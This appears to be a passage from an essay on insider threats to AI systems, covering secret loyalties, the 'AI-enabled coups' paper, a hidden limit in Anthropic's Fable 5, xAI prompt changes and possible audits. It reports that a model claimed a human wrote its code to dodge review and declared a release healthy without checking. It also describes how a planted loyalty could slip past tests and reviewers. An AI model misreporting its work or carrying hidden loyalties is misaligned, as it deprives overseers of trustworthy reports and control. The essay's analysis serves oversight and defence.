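People who hold a model's weights can also examine its internal activity. Anthropic writes in the system card that its researchers did this with Mythos 5 and concluded that the model recognised some of its reckless actions as transgressive while taking them. The card also covers tests of whether the model can hide a secret password and whether it can deliberately take an action only very rarely. Such tests may reveal what a model can conceal, but they are a weaker defence against an insider, who may know exactly which tests the company runs and can choose a behaviour that none of them covers.

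### When the leadership gives the order

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use future AI systems, more capable than today's, to seize control of a country. This is an extreme case of the problem of insiders with authority. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, discussed the argument at length in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

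A head of government who wants to ignore the law depends on officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems loyal only to the leader did their jobs, the leader would have far fewer people to persuade. Davidson and colleagues call these loyalties "singular". They may be open, as when a system obeys whoever is at the top of an institution.

Secret loyalties are closer to a sabotage release. The people in charge of an AI project build a system that appears to serve its users but will later favour its makers. A chief executive could use the company's own AI researchers and hacking tools to build in a loyalty that nobody else could detect. Governments and armies might then install the system themselves, just as developers installed node-ipc. The plotters would not need to control all the armed forces, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units could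 not intervene.

Davidson and colleagues also worry about exclusive access. A few senior people could gain more power if they had AI that was much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, designing weapons and breaking into computers. Goldman quotes a related complaint about Fable 5 from Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI. Howard objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier AI research while saying it would hinder others who tried. He thought this would increase the imbalance of power without stopping the technology from advancing.

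Fable 5's limit shows that a company's leadership can approve a change that quietly makes a model less useful to selected people, and that its staff can put that change into service. It is poor evidence that anyone is planning a coup, because Anthropic announced the limit, aimed it at a narrow kind of work and abandoned the secrecy after a day of criticism. No public case shows a company planting a secret loyalty in a model, and it is uncertain whether anyone could make one that survived years of further training and testing.

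The paper's remedies resemble some of the defences for packages, but people outside the project do more of the checking. AI companies should make and enforce rules against misuse, inspect their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced models with several groups. Governments should supervise the companies more closely, set principles for their own use of AI and buy systems for critical jobs from several independent suppliers.

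Using several suppliers is the most practical of these because it works even if nobody can interpret the models' weights. A ministry that ran two companies' models on the same task could investigate when they disagreed, and one chief executive could not corrupt both. Running two models would cost more, and the check would fail if both shared a hidden fault, for example because one company had trained its model on the other's output.

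### Staff, reviewers and contracts

A good objection to the comparison with lone maintainers is that the head of an AI company probably could not add a hidden behaviour to a major model without help, whereas Squires could write, approve and publish a change to colors.js by himself. Engineers would have to prepare the training data or the classifier, others would test the result, and someone would have to put it into service. Any of them could object, resign or tell a journalist. The company also has contracts with paying customers and a reputation that affects its income.

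Some of the evidence supports this. ByteDance caught its intern and had several ways to punish him. Anthropic backed down over its Fable 5 policy within about a day, whereas Squires never repaired colors.js himself. Former employees can also speak with some authority. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, publicly criticized the policy.

But these protections work best against a junior employee who acts alone, and even then not reliably. xAI's reviewers overlooked the February 2025 change, and someone got around them in May. When leadership supports a change, review can make it work better without making it less likely. Anthropic's staff built the hidden limit, described it in the system card and released it. Some may have objected in private, but outside pressure reversed the decision, and that pressure began with a published paragraph. If Anthropic had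 left that paragraph out, the critics would have had nothing to quote unless an employee had leaked the plan.

Contracts have the same weakness, because a customer can complain about a breach only after noticing it. The terms may also favour the company, as they did here, since Anthropic could point to a rule against using Claude to build competing models.

A leader may also need fewer people's help as AI systems do more of the work. Anthropic's examples of Mythos 5's shortcomings compared with human researchers include one in which Claude tried to claim that a human had written its code, to avoid a second review, and another in which it reported that a production release was healthy without checking it properly. Managers didn't order either action, but both examples show AI taking part in writing and checking releases, the stages at which a human colleague might refuse. If one executive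 controlled both the AI system that wrote a change and the one that reviewed it, a two-person approval rule would in effect require only that executive's consent.

An AI company is better protected than a small npm package against an angry individual, but it may not be better protected against its own leadership, particularly if a change to a model is small, few people work on it and nobody makes it public.

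### What developers promise and what outsiders can check

xAI and Anthropic have both made public statements that bear on who may change a released system and how users will find out. The xAI promises date from May 2025, and the Anthropic statements come from its 2026 system card and its announcement about Fable 5.

| Public statement | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
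|---|---|---|
| xAI will publish Grok's system prompts | The text on GitHub and its history of changes | That Grok is using the same text |
| xAI employees will need a review before changing a prompt | Whether unexplained changes keep appearing in Grok's answers | Who reviewed a change, and whether anyone can waive the rule |
| Anthropic will show users each time the limit on frontier AI work takes effect | Whether notices appear and programs receive a reason | That no other, hidden limit is active |
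| Anthropic tests its models before release and publishes the results | The published results and the reports of outside testers | That the service still behaves like the version they tested |

xAI had already fallen short of its promise about prompts by July 2025, when Willison could not find the sentence that the company blamed. Its promise of review is even harder for outsiders to check. xAI said publicly that employees would be unable to change a prompt alone, but it did not make clear whether the company's leaders could.

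Anthropic publishes more about its testing. The METR research group and the UK's AI Security Institute both examined Mythos 5, and METR's work supported Anthropic's conclusion that the model was well below the company's human engineers in automated AI research. Unless otherwise noted, the results in the system card come from the final version of the model, and Anthropic identifies whether each test used Mythos 5 or Fable 5. This gives outsiders some evidence about the weights at release, but it cannot rule out a later change to the prompt or classifiers, or a steering vector that the company applies to particular customers.

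The published document can change as well. On 11 June Anthropic replaced its description of the hidden limit, and readers who want the original wording now need an older copy or quotations such as those by Willison and thezvi. To its credit, the company listed the replacement in a changelog at the front, along with a 25 June correction to the summary's description of alignment risk, the danger that the model itself acts against people's intentions. For sixteen days the summary had called this risk "low", while the detailed section called it "very low".

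AI companies could adopt a version of the signed records that npm and PyPI use. An outside auditor with access to a company's computers could certify that the weights in use were the ones the testers had examined. But according to xAI, all of Grok's changes in 2025 were in a prompt or the surrounding code, so a certificate covering only the weights would not have revealed them. The auditor would also need a dated record of the prompts, classifiers and code in use, including any that applied only to certain customers, and the company's leaders would have to be unable to turn that record off.
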